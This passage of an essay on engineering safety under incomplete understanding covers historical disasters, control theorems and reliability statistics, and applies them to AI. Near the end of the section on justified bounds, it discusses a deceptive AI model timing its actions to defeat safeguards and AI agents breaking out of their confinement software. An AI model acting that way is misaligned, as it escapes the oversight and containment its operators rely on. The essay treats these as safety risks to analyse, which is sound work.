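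On 10 January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline grounded its Comets. Engineers did not know which failure they needed to prevent, so they made dozens of changes to cover every cause they could think of. Flights resumed on 23 March, but sixteen days later another Comet broke up south of Naples, killing 21.

Investigators at Farnborough in England then put a whole Comet fuselage in a water tank. They repeatedly pressurized and depressurized the cabin while jacks bent the wings, reproducing the main loads of a flight in minutes. As in the boiler test, the water prevented an explosion that would have scattered the evidence. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,060 flights, including roughly 1,230 real ones, from a crack that had started at the corner of an opening. Wreckage from the sea off Elba also showed metal fatigue.

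The earlier tests had been misleading. Part of a cabin had survived at least 16,000 cycles of pressure, but the engineers had first tested the same part at twice working pressure. That had slightly stretched the metal at the most stressed points, making it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in aircraft carrying passengers. The aircraft lost near Elba had made 1,290 pressurised flights, and the one lost near Naples only about 900.

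De Havilland rebuilt the Comet with thicker skin and rounder windows. Manufacturers began testing whole fuselages for fatigue, and designers arranged structures so that other parts could carry the load when one cracked. Engineers had to find where cracks would start and make sure that inspectors could discover them before they grew too long, but they could do this without predicting how every crystal in the metal would behave.

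Knowing about fatigue has not ended fatigue accidents. In 1988 part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 after many small cracks had joined up, and a flight attendant died. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) uses this accident to challenge the idea that failures always result from errors and are in principle foreseeable. If Downer is right, engineers will discover some gaps in their knowledge only in service, however careful they are. But the rest of the aircraft held together and the pilots landed it, which suggests that design can limit the harm from a failure that nobody foresaw.

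### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954, American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The yield was about 15 megatons instead of the roughly 6 they expected. They understood the main reactions well enough to build the bomb, but they were wrong about one ingredient of its fuel.

The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The scientists were relying on lithium-6, which absorbs a neutron (n) and produces helium and tritium (T), a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily:

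⁶Li + n → ⁴He + T

About 60 per cent of the lithium was lithium-7, which they expected to contribute very little. But when a fast enough neutron strikes lithium-7, this can happen:

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + T + n

The reaction produced tritium they had not expected and left a neutron free to cause further reactions. More fusion also released more neutrons into the bomb's uranium, which increased the yield further.

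Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands to the east, and the US authorities evacuated more than 200 Marshall Islanders only after they had been exposed to it. The ash also sickened the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone, one of whom died that September. The error in the yield was only part of the cause, because the test's commanders also went ahead after hearing that the winds were becoming less favourable.

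Later predictions were better because they included the missing reaction, which reduced one source of surprise. Planners also enlarged the danger zone, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty to stop testing in the atmosphere. The treaty greatly reduced the harm that a surprise could cause.

### Chernobyl

*The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, only partly supports a common description of the accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. According to that description, the experts understood the physics and the operators did not.

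A reactor runs steadily when each splitting of an atomic nucleus leads, on average, to exactly one more. If the average is k, physicists define the reactivity as:

ρ = (k − 1) / k

A reactor's power rises when its reactivity, ρ, is positive. A small share of the neutrons, β, emerges after a delay, which normally keeps the rise slow enough to control. If ρ exceeds β, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and power may surge within a second or so.

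In the Chernobyl reactor, graphite slowed the neutrons so that they would split more nuclei, while water carried away the heat and absorbed some neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water because it is much less dense, so in most conditions more boiling left more neutrons to continue the reaction. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, a void being a bubble of steam. It can create a dangerous loop in which extra power makes more steam, which raises the power again.

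Calculations after the accident showed that losing all the cooling water would lower the reactivity by 2β with fresh fuel, but raise it by 4β to 5β with fuel in its normal, partly used state. The designers had calculated that the reactivity would at first rise by 2β and then fall, shutting the reactor down. They had not calculated the void coefficient for power levels below half the normal maximum. Measurements from 1973 onwards had shown large positive values, but neither the designers nor the regulator gave them enough weight.

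The control rods had another flaw. Operators shut the reactor down by lowering rods that absorb neutrons. A length of graphite hung beneath the absorbing part of most rods. When a rod was fully raised, this graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water below it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out that water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite does. Reactivity in the lower part of the core could therefore rise before the absorber arrived. Lowering the rods all the way took 18 seconds.

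The danger was greatest when nearly all the rods were fully raised. Operators had to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core as a reserve. Later research found that with a reserve of only 7 rods, an emergency shutdown would add reactivity for its first eight seconds. The operators thought the limit existed to help them balance the power across the core. The computer that calculated the reserve was about 50 metres from their controls and took 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation.

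On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a turbine could keep powering the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The reactor's power had fallen unexpectedly, and they could raise it only to 200 megawatts, not the planned 700. They changed the test and continued, with the reserve below the limit. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the shutdown button at 01:23:40, and three seconds later alarms signalled a runaway rise in power. The explosion destroyed the reactor, and 28 people died of radiation sickness within months.

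Experts still disagree about what started the surge. INSAG-7 says the rods were probably a decisive factor, together with steam that formed as the pumps slowed. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the rod effect in 1983, and tests at the Chernobyl reactor itself had revealed it the same year. The chief design engineer informed other plants and promised to change the design, but made no change. Many people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

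Anatoly Dyatlov, deputy chief engineer at Chernobyl, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the reactor's documentation had never mentioned that a low reserve of inserted control rods could reverse the effect of the emergency shutdown system. He had an interest in clearing himself, but INSAG-7 also concludes that the operators did not understand the danger. It criticises them, however, for improvising the test, and notes that their arrangement of the rods would have weakened the emergency shutdown even without the graphite flaw.

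Soviet engineers later changed the remaining reactors of this type. They added absorbers and more enriched fuel to reduce the void coefficient, redesigned the control rods and installed 24 fast ones that act within 2.5 seconds. They also displayed the rod reserve in the control room and banned steady running below 700 megawatts. After these changes, safety depended much less on operators understanding the danger, because the reactor itself was less likely to run away.

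### Mechanism, failure mode or margin

In most of these cases, safety improved most directly when people learned how the technology failed. Boiler owners learned to keep up the water and look for cracked plates, and anaesthetists learned to watch a patient's oxygen. Bridge engineers could stiffen a deck without a complete theory of turbulent air. The German engineer Joachim Scheer reached a similar conclusion from his study of bridge failures. *Failed Bridges* (The Happy Pontist, 2010), a review on a bridge engineer's blog, quotes him as finding hardly any case that "could have been prevented by more detailed calculation". Designers had usually left some possibility out of their calculations or been reckless.

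This is a weaker argument against deep understanding than it first appears. Someone who studies a mechanism more deeply may notice a possibility that nobody had thought to calculate. Castle Bravo is the clearest example, because the missing knowledge was about the mechanism itself and one unexpected yield could do enormous harm. A defender of deep understanding could add that the Franklin Institute had to learn how steam behaves before it could dismiss false theories of boiler explosions.

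In each disaster, though, what the designers needed to know was small compared with everything nobody knew about the system. The bomb's designers needed to know about one more reaction, and the Comet's needed to know the stress around a few openings. Those gaps were easy to identify only afterwards. The case for studying the whole mechanism is strongest when people have no good way to tell beforehand which details matter.

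Wide margins helped, but only against the dangers they were designed for. Testing a boiler above its working pressure reveals weak plates. The Comet's cabin passed a more severe pressure test and then failed from fatigue, a different danger, and its engineers were less cautious because they trusted the test. Chernobyl's operators were required to keep a minimum rod reserve but misunderstood its purpose. They would have had more reason to follow the rule strictly if they had known that falling below the minimum could make the shutdown system increase the reactor's power.

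People learned most from failures that were frequent and separate. Steam engineers had thousands of burst boilers to study, and doctors had even more patients. The Comet's engineers had the wreckage of two crashes and a tank in which they could safely reproduce the failure. Reactor designers also had useful warnings, but organisations did not act on them, and more accidents would not have helped if the designers still ignored the reports.

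Engineers now often demand near-complete understanding of a critical system before using it, partly in response to failures that earlier generations accepted. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that designers make such understanding easier to achieve by keeping the critical parts small and separate from everything else. People once made boilers safe with less knowledge, but many died before they succeeded.

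### Remembered cases are not a random sample

These six cases can refute sweeping claims, but they are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often a gap in understanding leads to disaster. People remember them because they were dramatic or because they illustrate a point well.

To judge whether gaps in understanding make disaster more likely, a historian needs to count them in technologies that never failed as well as in those that did. Suppose that 90 per cent of technological disasters involved an important gap. If 90 per cent of all technologies have such gaps, those with gaps fail no more often than the rest. If only half of all technologies have them, disaster is nine times as likely with a gap as without one. Inquiries seldom investigate technologies that never failed.

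A list of failures can reflect how people compiled it. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* discusses an American database in which New York seemed to have many bridge failures. New York ran the database and was probably better at reporting its own cases. Failures across the country also jumped in 1993, when the Mississippi and Missouri rivers flooded. Without this context, a reader could mistake the effects of better reporting or a flood for bad engineering.

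A steamboat passenger's risk per mile fell between 1825 and 1850. Explosions rose from 4 in 1825 to 16 in 1850, on Langlois and colleagues' figures, but travel grew about 32-fold. Newspapers had more explosions to report, and a letter in Scientific American claimed that disasters had been constantly increasing before the 1852 law.

The bridge collapses that Sibly and Walker studied came in 1847, 1879, 1907, 1940 and 1970, or about 30 years apart. They suggested that engineers might forget old lessons over a generation, but offered the timing only as a point for discussion. In the 1990s Petroski speculated that a major failure would occur around 2000, most likely in a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running directly to towers, but no such bridge collapsed around then.

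Petroski then proposed, as the next event in the cycle, two new footbridges in Paris and London that had swayed so much under pedestrians that the authorities closed them. Both showed an unexpected kind of behaviour, but neither fell down. Brady reports that Petroski excluded the fatal collapse of a Minneapolis road bridge in 2007 because undersized connecting plates, rather than a new type of behaviour, had caused it. Each choice has a reason, but a cycle of five events is weak evidence when people can decide afterwards which later events count. The idea that designers extend successful methods too far does not depend on the cycle.

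People can also change their minds about what kind of failure a disaster was. In 1986 the IAEA's advisers, relying on Soviet testimony, put most of the blame for Chernobyl on operators who had broken rules. Six years later, with new information about the control rods, they gave much more weight to the reactor's design. A historian relying on the first report would have classified the accident as a case of disobedience, but after the second it looks largely like a case of missing knowledge.

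The most serious gap in the record, which nobody can fill, is that it includes only failures that left people who could investigate them and engineers who could try again. The record would look the same whether failures that leave no one to learn from them are impossible or have not happened yet.

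## When a system can be kept safe without a full model of it

We can't learn from accident records how much people need to know about a system whose first failure would be final. Mathematics can help, because a theorem covers every system that meets its conditions, including systems nobody has built yet. Some theorems show how engineers can guarantee safety while knowing very little about part of a system. Others, about control and computation, seem to show that a controller has to understand whatever it controls, or that nobody can prove a complex program safe, but they prove less than that.

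### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), described control as a kind of game. A disturbance arrives, the controller picks a response, and the two together determine the outcome. The controller aims to keep the number of different outcomes small.

Suppose a room's heater has three settings, which warm the room by 0, 4 or 8 degrees. There are twelve kinds of weather, which would cool the room by 1 degree, 2 degrees and so on up to 12. A thermostat could respond like this:

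| Weather would cool the room by | Heater adds | Room ends up too cold by |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees | 0 degrees | 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees |
| 5, 6, 7 or 8 degrees | 4 degrees | 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees |
| 9, 10, 11 or 12 degrees | 8 degrees | 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees |

The thermostat has reduced twelve kinds of weather to four final temperatures, the fewest possible with three settings. At any one setting, each kind of weather leads to a different final temperature, so a setting can produce a given temperature in only one kind of weather. Three settings can therefore produce that temperature in at most three kinds of weather, and twelve kinds must lead to at least 12/3 = 4 final temperatures.

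This is Ashby's law of requisite variety. It holds whenever no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. People usually measure variety V in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction. If D stands for the disturbances, R for the responses and E for the outcomes, then:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

For the heater, in bits, this is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2, and two bits correspond to four outcomes.

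Many systems absorb some disturbances on their own. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online article on cybernetics, accounts for this by subtracting another term, K. If thick walls reduced the twelve kinds of weather to six different effects, with two kinds producing each effect, K would be 1 bit and the heater could reduce the number of outcomes to two.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law a "limited tautology" and warns that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may miss good options. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* also describes it as a very simple theorem but calls its consequences profound. No experiment could refute the arithmetic, but finding out whether a real system meets the law's condition requires examining that system.

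Under the law, a safeguard can be simpler than the system it guards if more than one outcome is safe, which is usually the case. If the people in the room are comfortable at up to 4 degrees below the ideal, three heater settings are enough. The thermostat then has to detect which of three bands the weather falls in, but not what causes the wind. A boiler's relief valve does little more than open and close, but it works for many different fires because any pressure below the limit is acceptable. The law is more worrying for a system that can do harm in many ways, each of which needs its own response.

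### The good regulator theorem

Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant later made the bolder claim, in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system* (1970), that anyone who wants the best and simplest control of a system must make a model of it. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* reports that the paper has more than 1,700 citations, although people dispute whether it proves what its title claims.

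In the theorem, a system is in some state s, the regulator makes a response r, and the two together determine an outcome z. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure the variation by entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely.

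The theorem concerns regulators that achieve the lowest possible entropy in outcomes. The simplest such regulator always makes the same response in the same state, so its response is a function of the state, r = h(s). To see why, suppose a system spends half its time in state A and half in state B. In A, the regulator always produces outcome 1. In B, it tosses a coin to choose between a response that leads to outcome 1 and another that leads to outcome 2. Outcome 1 then occurs 75 per cent of the time, and the entropy is about 0.81 bits. If the regulator always produced outcome 1 in B as well, the entropy would be zero.

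The same reasoning works in general. A regulator that mixes two outcomes in one state can lower the entropy by favouring whichever is already more common overall, so a regulator that minimises the entropy never mixes them. It may still switch between responses that lead to the same outcome, but this doesn't lower the entropy, and the simplest regulator uses only one of those responses.

Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its responses follow the system's states. They admit that some equally successful regulators are not models, but consider them unnecessarily complex.

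John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, thinks the paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he objects that "model" means very little here, since a regulator that just copies the system's state to its output would count as one. So would a heater that is always on, because a constant response is also a function of the state. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* similarly calls the theorem correct but trivial.

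The proof also assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state. Wentworth relaxes this by giving the regulator data from which it could infer the state. The simplest optimal regulator then responds as if it had inferred the state first. But a long list of inputs and responses could produce the same behaviour without inferring the state.

Low entropy is also a poor measure of safety, because outcomes can be consistently bad. If a boiler bursts every time it is lit, the entropy of its outcomes is zero. Conant and Ashby discuss defining success as staying within a set of good outcomes, but their theorem uses entropy instead.

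Wentworth's repair gives conditions under which a regulator really does have to contain a model. The regulator gets some data, stores a summary of it, gets more data later and then acts. Wentworth shows that the summary must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's possible states, given the early data, if:

- the regulator makes the best possible decisions;
- it has to keep the early information until it acts;
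- it stores as little information as it can;
- the later data can present it with so many different decisions that any difference in the probabilities would change the best choice in at least one of them.

Suppose a day stoker leaves the night stoker a note about the boiler, and paper is expensive. If the note must help with any decision the night stoker might face, the ideal note gives the probability of every condition the boiler could be in, and nothing else. One word is enough if he only has to decide whether to put the fire out.

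Preventing a catastrophe can be more like leaving the one-word note. It also doesn't require the best possible decisions, since a stoker who puts the fire out too often is wasteful but safe. Someone who also wants as much useful work as possible in all circumstances comes much closer to Wentworth's conditions and will need a fuller model.

### Staying inside a safe region

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, define regulation in a way that suits safety better. They start with a good set, G, which contains the acceptable states of the controller and its surroundings taken together. The controller is a good regulator if G contains a region R that the whole system never leaves once it is inside. If h is the rule that turns each state into the next one, then:

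h(R) ⊆ R ⊆ G

An engineer only has to check a single step. If every state in R leads to a state in R, a system that starts in R will always stay in it.

Suppose the good set for a room is any temperature from 19 to 25°C. The room warms at a rate of 0 to 1 degree a minute with the heater on, and cools at a rate of 0 to 1 degree a minute with it off. Once a minute, a thermostat turns the heater on if the temperature is below 22 degrees and off otherwise. Let R be the range from 21 to 23 degrees. If the room is between 21 and 22 degrees at a check, it can warm by at most 1 degree before the next one, so it stays below 23. If it is between 22 and 23 degrees, it can cool by at most 1 degree, so it stays at 21 or above, and a temperature that starts in R therefore never leaves it.

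This proof holds for any room that stays within the limits, whatever its walls are made of and wherever the draughts come from. It fails if someone opens a window in midwinter and the room loses 5 degrees in a minute, because the temperature could fall from 22 to 17 before the thermostat checks it again.

Virgo and colleagues point out that it may be much easier to prove that one region works than to find the largest region that does. Safety engineers can use this by restricting a system to conditions they understand and leaving the rest unexplored, though they will sometimes forbid harmless conditions.

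Virgo and colleagues also defend a version of Conant and Ashby's slogan. They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as its sensors respond. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer chooses to describe the system, so a good regulator need not contain a detailed model in the ordinary sense.

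### The small-gain theorem

Engineers use robust control to design controllers for systems they know only roughly. One of their main tools is the small-gain theorem, which applies to two components connected in a loop, so that each one's output feeds into the other. A component's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal. If each component is stable by itself and the product of their gains is less than 1, the loop is stable, which means that a limited disturbance can cause only a limited response.

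In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems*, Zames (1966) proved a version of this that holds even when the components are nonlinear or their behavior changes over time. He observed that engineers can often judge stability from "gross features of input-output behavior".

Suppose an engineer knows that one component has a gain of 0.5. She knows almost nothing about the other except that it is stable and its gain is at most 1.5. The product is 0.75. A disturbance of size 1 can return from its first trip round the loop with a size of at most 0.75, from its second with at most 0.75², and so on. The total at the point where it entered is at most:

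1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4

The disturbance can grow to at most four times its original size, even if the unknown component has a thousand interacting parts.

The guarantee depends on the figure of 1.5 being roughly right. NASA's *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025) defines the stability margin as 1 divided by the known gain, which gives 2 here. If the unknown component's true gain is 1.9, the loop is still stable, but a disturbance could grow to 20 times its original size instead of 4. If the true gain is 2.2, the product of the two gains is 1.1, so a signal could grow by 10 per cent on every trip around the loop and reach about 117 times its original size after 50 trips.

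With a gain of 2.2, the engineer can no longer rule out failure, though the loop may still work because the signal may come back out of step and partly cancel itself. For linear components whose behaviour doesn't change over time, NASA shows how to construct an unknown component that would destabilise the loop whenever the bound on its gain is looser than the margin. This component sends one frequency back at full strength and exactly in step, so an oscillation never dies away. Engineers can put it into a detailed simulation to see how much damage it would do.

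NASA also compares two controllers for the same machine. The engineers' model was accurate to about 10 per cent for slow signals but much less accurate for fast ones. The slower controller could tolerate more than three times the uncertainty the engineers had allowed for. The faster controller reacted about five times as fast, but it acted on fast signals that the model described badly. It was therefore stable if the model was exactly right, but not for every error the engineers considered possible. Engineers who want more performance from a machine may have to understand it better. In another example, a simplified spinning satellite, an unknown component with a gain of only 0.1 could destabilise the controls.

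Control engineers have also relied on assumptions that real machines did not meet. Adaptive controllers adjust their own settings as they run, and early proofs of their stability assumed that the designer's model had the right general form. But real machines have fast vibrations and delays that such models leave out. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of continuous-time adaptive control algorithms in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, found that two parts of the adaptation process had no upper limit on their gain. Inputs that oscillated at certain frequencies could therefore make a controller keep raising its own settings until the unmodeled vibrations and delays made the machine unstable.

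### What Rice's theorem rules out

If the unknown part of a system is a computer program, it would help to have a tool that could tell whether any given program is dangerous, but no such tool can work in every case. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do, rather than how their code looks, that some programs have and others don't. Rice showed that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has the property.

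The proof relies on Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can always determine whether a program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The program would run forever if the procedure predicted that it would stop, and stop if the procedure predicted that it would run forever, so the prediction would be wrong in both cases.

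No checker can always determine whether a program will ever open a certain valve. If one could, it could also determine whether any program P stops, which Turing showed no procedure can always do. We could write a new program that first runs P, disconnected from the valve, and then opens the valve. The new program would open the valve if and only if P stops. A similar construction works for any other non-trivial property of a program's behaviour.

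Many individual programs can still be proved safe. A program that adds ten numbers and has no access to the valve will never open it, which is easy to verify. A checker can also return "don't know" as a third answer. If it approves only programs it can prove safe, it will never approve a dangerous one, but it will reject some safe ones.

Designers can then write programs that such a checker can handle, for example by using only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, so that every program is sure to stop. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. They had designed it with the proof in mind and kept it to about 8,700 lines of C code. Even so, the proof took years and assumed, among other things, that the hardware worked correctly.

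Rice's theorem is therefore a reason to design systems that people can check, rather than to build anything and hope to check it later. For neural networks, the main obstacles to bounding behaviour are the size of the network and the number of possible inputs. Rice's theorem matters less there because a network takes a fixed number of steps to make one prediction.

### Computational irreducibility

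Some systems may be impossible to predict without running them, even for someone who knows every rule they follow. Stephen Wolfram named this computational irreducibility in the 1980s, when he was studying grids of coloured squares. The top row of a grid is white except for one black square in the middle, and a rule sets the colour of each square below from the three nearest squares in the row above. Under the rule he numbered 30, the middle of the pattern looks random. Nobody has found a much quicker way to work out the middle square of the millionth row than working through the rows before it.

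*The limited upside of interpretability*, an online essay, argues that advanced AI will probably be irreducible too. It draws on the ecologist Brian Beckage and colleagues, who contrast the solar system with ecosystems. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in millions of years without following every orbit, but ecologists can't do the same for a forest, partly because species create opportunities for one another that nobody could list beforehand. If an AI system's interactions with the world are similarly complex, the quickest way to learn what it will do in some environment is to run it there, however closely researchers have studied its circuits.

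The essay's main cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion European attempt to simulate the brain in detail. It attributes the project's failure to irreducibility, but a neuroscientist it quotes called the attempt "radically premature", which suggests that scientists knew too little about the brain, not that a simulation could never work. The comparison between AI and living systems is an analogy, and nobody has proved that any particular AI model is irreducible.

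Even if the essay is right about AI, irreducibility only prevents shortcuts to detailed predictions. The essay accepts that rougher predictions may still be possible. Ecologists, for example, can predict roughly which trees a forest will contain without knowing which one will fill a particular gap. The essay therefore favors simple safety plans, such as limiting the actions an AI system can take, though it predicts that companies will find these systems less useful than they would like.

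A commenter replied that people might use detailed knowledge of a model to make rough predictions about it. Someone who knew roughly how AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, worked could predict that it would win, even though nobody can predict each of its moves without running it. The commenter thinks interpretability might similarly show whether an AI system will kill everyone, without showing how it will answer every question.

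The chess example shows that a rough prediction can be useful, but making one depends on knowing what AlphaZero is trying to do. A confident prediction that an AI system will achieve its aims is reassuring only if we know the aims are harmless. The essay's author answered that experiments would still be the best source of information, and that researchers should make them less dangerous, as virologists do by working in high-containment laboratories.

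People can work out how far Rule 30's pattern could spread, even though they can't predict the middle of it. A square's colour depends only on its nearest neighbours in the row above, so the black region can spread by at most one square to each side per row. After 1,000 rows, every square more than 1,000 places to the left or right of the start must be white. Someone who only cares about those distant squares doesn't need to predict the middle.

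### Ignorance within a justified bound

People don't need to know every detail of a system if they have good reason to believe that the effects of the unknown part are limited. A thermostat designer can ignore draughts if the room never loses more than 1 degree a minute, and a control engineer can ignore the inside of a component if its gain never exceeds 1.5. The limit has to apply to the quantity that matters for the harm and hold in all the conditions in which the system will operate.

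Measurements alone seldom justify such a limit. Suppose a component has a gain of 1 at almost every frequency but a gain of 3 in one narrow band. An engineer could test fifty frequencies outside that band and record a maximum gain of 1. If the rest of the loop had a known gain of 0.5, she would calculate a product of 0.5 and expect a wide margin. The true product would be 1.5, and the loop might be unstable. She could set a sounder limit by understanding why the component cannot amplify signals more strongly, or by installing a limiter that cuts off large signals.

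A justified limit protects against a deceptive model better than an estimate of how often several safeguards will fail together, because the model could defeat the estimate by choosing when to act. The small-gain theorem covers the worst that any component within the limit could do, whether the component behaves randomly or as if an enemy had designed it.

This advantage disappears if the part that isn't understood can change the limit. A fire cannot loosen the spring on a relief valve, but an AI system may be able to find a weakness in the software that confines it, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. Anyone who relies on confinement instead of understanding the model therefore needs to understand the barrier very well and know enough about the model's abilities to judge whether it could get through.

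## What testing can show without understanding

Engineers who have no theory of the limits of a system's behavior can still run it many times and count the failures. They can then use statistics to calculate how much confidence a run of successes justifies. That confidence is enough for many purposes, but it is far less than people want for an airliner's flight controls or an AI model that answers billions of requests.

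### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The probability that it passes n trials in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ

Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make the observed run of passes less than 5 per cent likely. At the largest value they cannot rule out, e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05, which is about 3. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore:

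p ≤ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can rule out failure rates above 1 per cent. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials cannot show that.

The same reasoning applies to operating hours if failures occur at a constant average rate. A common requirement for critical equipment in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is some 340,000 years for one unit or 340 years for 1,000 units running at once.

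The requirement isn't excessive. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, so the chance that at least one of them fails is higher.

### Attempts to get round the arithmetic

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for a way to avoid such long tests and concluded that there wasn't one. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Just waiting for its first failure would take 10 billion hours on average, which is over a million years for one unit, or 114 years for 10,000 units tested at once.

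One possible short cut is to measure how quickly a program improves as programmers repair it and project the trend forward. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, a program's probability of failing on each input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Testers find the common bugs first, so the remaining ones are rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

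Separate teams could also write three versions of a program, with the majority output being used. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about once in 100 million hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

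Testing the versions together doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with two failing together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Someone who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives an input only once a month, and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they can simulate enough months in about 16 days, because the number of trials matters rather than the elapsed time. In a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. Engineers then have to worry more about whether the simulation is realistic and whether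 the software that marks the results can be trusted.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how long someone should expect a program to keep working, given how long it has worked so far. They considered an observer who starts out knowing almost nothing about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the program will survive another t hours is:

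R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should therefore put the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours at one half, but the chance of another million at only about 1 in 1,000.

Observers can conclude much more from the same test if they already have good reason to trust the system. Suppose engineers have studied a small program closely enough to be 90 per cent sure it has no dangerous fault. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will fail in the next 1,000 is less than 3 per cent, however often a faulty version would fail. A version that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that fails rarely will probably last another 1,000 hours. Some understanding of the program has reduced the estimated risk from 50 per cent to less than 3, without any extra testing.

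The 90 per cent needs its own justification, though. Littlewood and Strigini warn that people often place too much faith in a good development method. If a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that the next will succeed is only 11/12. They also calculate that engineers who want an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only 1,000, essentially have to believe before testing that the system will last the million.

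### How airliners become so reliable

Airliners are nevertheless extremely safe. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), John Downer argues that this is because aviation relies on long service records and slow design change more than on tests or complete models. Manufacturers make each new airliner much like earlier ones, whose weaknesses have already appeared in service. Investigators study those failures, and designers correct them.

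Aircraft in service fly far more hours than any test can provide. If 5,000 similar aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, they fly 150 million hours in ten years. If a certain kind of failure never occurs in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of two failures per 100 million hours. This is still 20 times the required rate, and the fleet would need 200 years to fly the 3 billion failure-free hours needed to support that rate. When designs change slowly, engineers can also count the hours flown by older models, as long as the new one is similar in the ways that matter. But passengers are aboard while the evidence accumulates. Downer doubts that reactors can become as reliable in the same way, since there are far fewer of them and one accident can do much more harm.

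DO-178B, the aircraft software standard when Littlewood and Strigini first wrote, required stricter working practices for more critical software but no demonstrated failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini had argued that nobody can demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. They report that engineers who defend the standard have used this argument to claim that regulators were right to certify software without such a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini reply that people still need to know which practices make failures rare, and that this is a question about probabilities.

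Downer gives engineers' understanding of their software less credit for aviation's safety than Bloomfield and Rushby do. Airliners have had careful analysis, slow design change and long service all at once, so their safety record doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

Engineers also disagree about whether to state such low rates at all. Ladkin (2005) advises them to give up claims of ultra-low failure rates that they cannot demonstrate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that they can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini say they never proposed one numerical limit for all systems. A shutdown program of a few lines may allow much stronger evidence of reliability than a large air traffic control system.

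### Two assumptions that often fail for AI

Developers can test a language model faster than engineers can test an aircraft, because many copies of the model can answer requests at once. But the model may also receive a huge number of requests in use. If a developer checks 100,000 answers and finds nothing dangerous, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is 3 in 100,000. At a billion requests a day, a model with that rate would give 30,000 dangerous answers daily. If the checker notices only half the dangerous answers, the bound doubles to 6 in 100,000.

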